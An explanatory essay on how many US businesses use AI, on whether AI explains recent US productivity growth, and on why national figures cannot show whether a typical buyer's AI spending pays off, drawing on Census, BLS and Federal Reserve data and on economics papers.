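Large businesses are more likely to use AI than very small ones. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that, across the six surveys to early October, an average of 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees had used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

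Comparisons over time need care because the Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10% of businesses said yes. It then asked about AI used in any business function. Since 19 October 2026, because of a presidential order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", and some respondents may not realise that this term includes the chatbots they already use.

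About a quarter of American businesses use AI, by the official measure. That share rose by 7.3 percentage points in less than a year, so about three in ten current users, or more if some earlier users stopped, were not using AI the previous November. Some of these businesses have had too little time to earn a return.

### How much of US productivity growth is due to AI?

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing it grew by only 0.3%. Growth for all nonfarm businesses over the year to the third quarter was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the 2.2% annual average the bureau calculated in March for the current business cycle,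 which began in late 2019. So productivity growth did not speed up in a year when the share of businesses using AI grew by about two-fifths.

Growth since 2022 has still been faster than in the 2010s, and economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Brynjolfsson thinks gains from AI are already visible. The Federal Reserve Board staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably has older causes.

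The timing supports the Federal Reserve economists' view. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) date the pickup in productivity growth to late 2022, when ChatGPT had just come out. In September 2023, only 3.7% of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). AI can hardly have started the pickup, though it could have contributed to growth in 2025 and 2026.

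If AI were driving the growth, the industries that use it most should have improved most. Çakır Melek and Miller found this pattern, but a few industries produced most of the gains and AI adoption explained little of the shift. Chad Syverson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, found a similar link in a paper for the think tank EIG (2026), but thought it might be due to chance. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) estimates AI's effect indirectly because the national accounts have no separate entry for it. The paper's main model suggests that AI raises productivity, but results from an alternative model qualify this finding.

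Part of the growth in output per hour may come from the business cycle. CSIS attributes the recent growth mainly to employers cutting hours without losing output. In the fourth quarter of 2025, for example, output grew by 1.5% while hours fell by 0.2%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, which reprinted the official release.

Investment in data centres can also raise output per hour before any customer benefits from AI. Building a data centre adds to national output, and it raises average productivity if the people building it produce more per hour than other workers. In July the Federal Reserve (2026) published a guide to distinguishing such investment-led growth from a wider transformation of the economy. The Fed saw limited signs of that transformation in data on output and jobs.

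Revisions add more uncertainty. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters while leaving output unchanged, which raised average productivity growth over the business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The bureau also cut its estimate of productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 from 2.8% to 1.8%. If AI raised productivity by 1% this year at firms that employ 32% of workers, national productivity growth would be about 0.3 percentage points higher, a difference that a revision could easily hide.

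### Why national productivity cannot show what buyers earned

Even perfect national figures would not show whether the typical buyer earned a return. If an American insurer buys $1 million of tokens from Anthropic and gets nothing for them, the insurer's contribution to GDP falls by $1 million, because the national accounts treat the tokens as an input. Anthropic's sales rise by the same amount, so GDP does not change, apart from the effect of any imported inputs. If the insurer is in Singapore, the tokens are an export and American GDP rises by $1 million.

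Conversely, if competition forces companies to pass their savings from AI on to customers, as in the earlier law firm example, national productivity rises even though those companies truthfully report no gain in profit.

### No effect, a hidden effect or a delayed one

When a study finds no effect, AI may have had no effect, an effect too small for the study to detect, or an effect that has not appeared yet. A study that estimates the change in productivity at zero, give or take 0.2 percentage points, shows that AI has had practically no effect. If the margin is 5 points, AI could be raising productivity by 4% without the study detecting it. Neither result rules out a gain next year.

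| Evidence | Which explanation fits best |
|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard, pay and hours | Little or no effect by the end of 2024, since the study could have detected anything above 2% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, productivity at individual firms | No effect at firms that don't use AI, and a mixture of all three explanations at those that do |
| *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, revenue per employee | Unclear, because the measure is too crude to separate the three |
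| Carollo and colleagues, national productivity | An effect too small to separate from other causes, with larger gains probably still to come |

Only later data can confirm that an effect was delayed. Researchers can check the executives' forecast in *Firm Data on AI* by surveying the same firms again in early 2029. If most still report no effect, delay will be a much weaker explanation.

The less a company spends on AI, the smaller the gain a study must detect to show whether the spending pays off. A company that spends $1,500 a month per employee needs a 10% gain to cover it, which should be visible in its accounts within a year or two. The median Ramp customer needs only 0.1%, and none of these studies is precise enough to detect that. Firm-level data can therefore show whether heavy spending on AI pays off, but they will probably never show whether the typical company's spending does.
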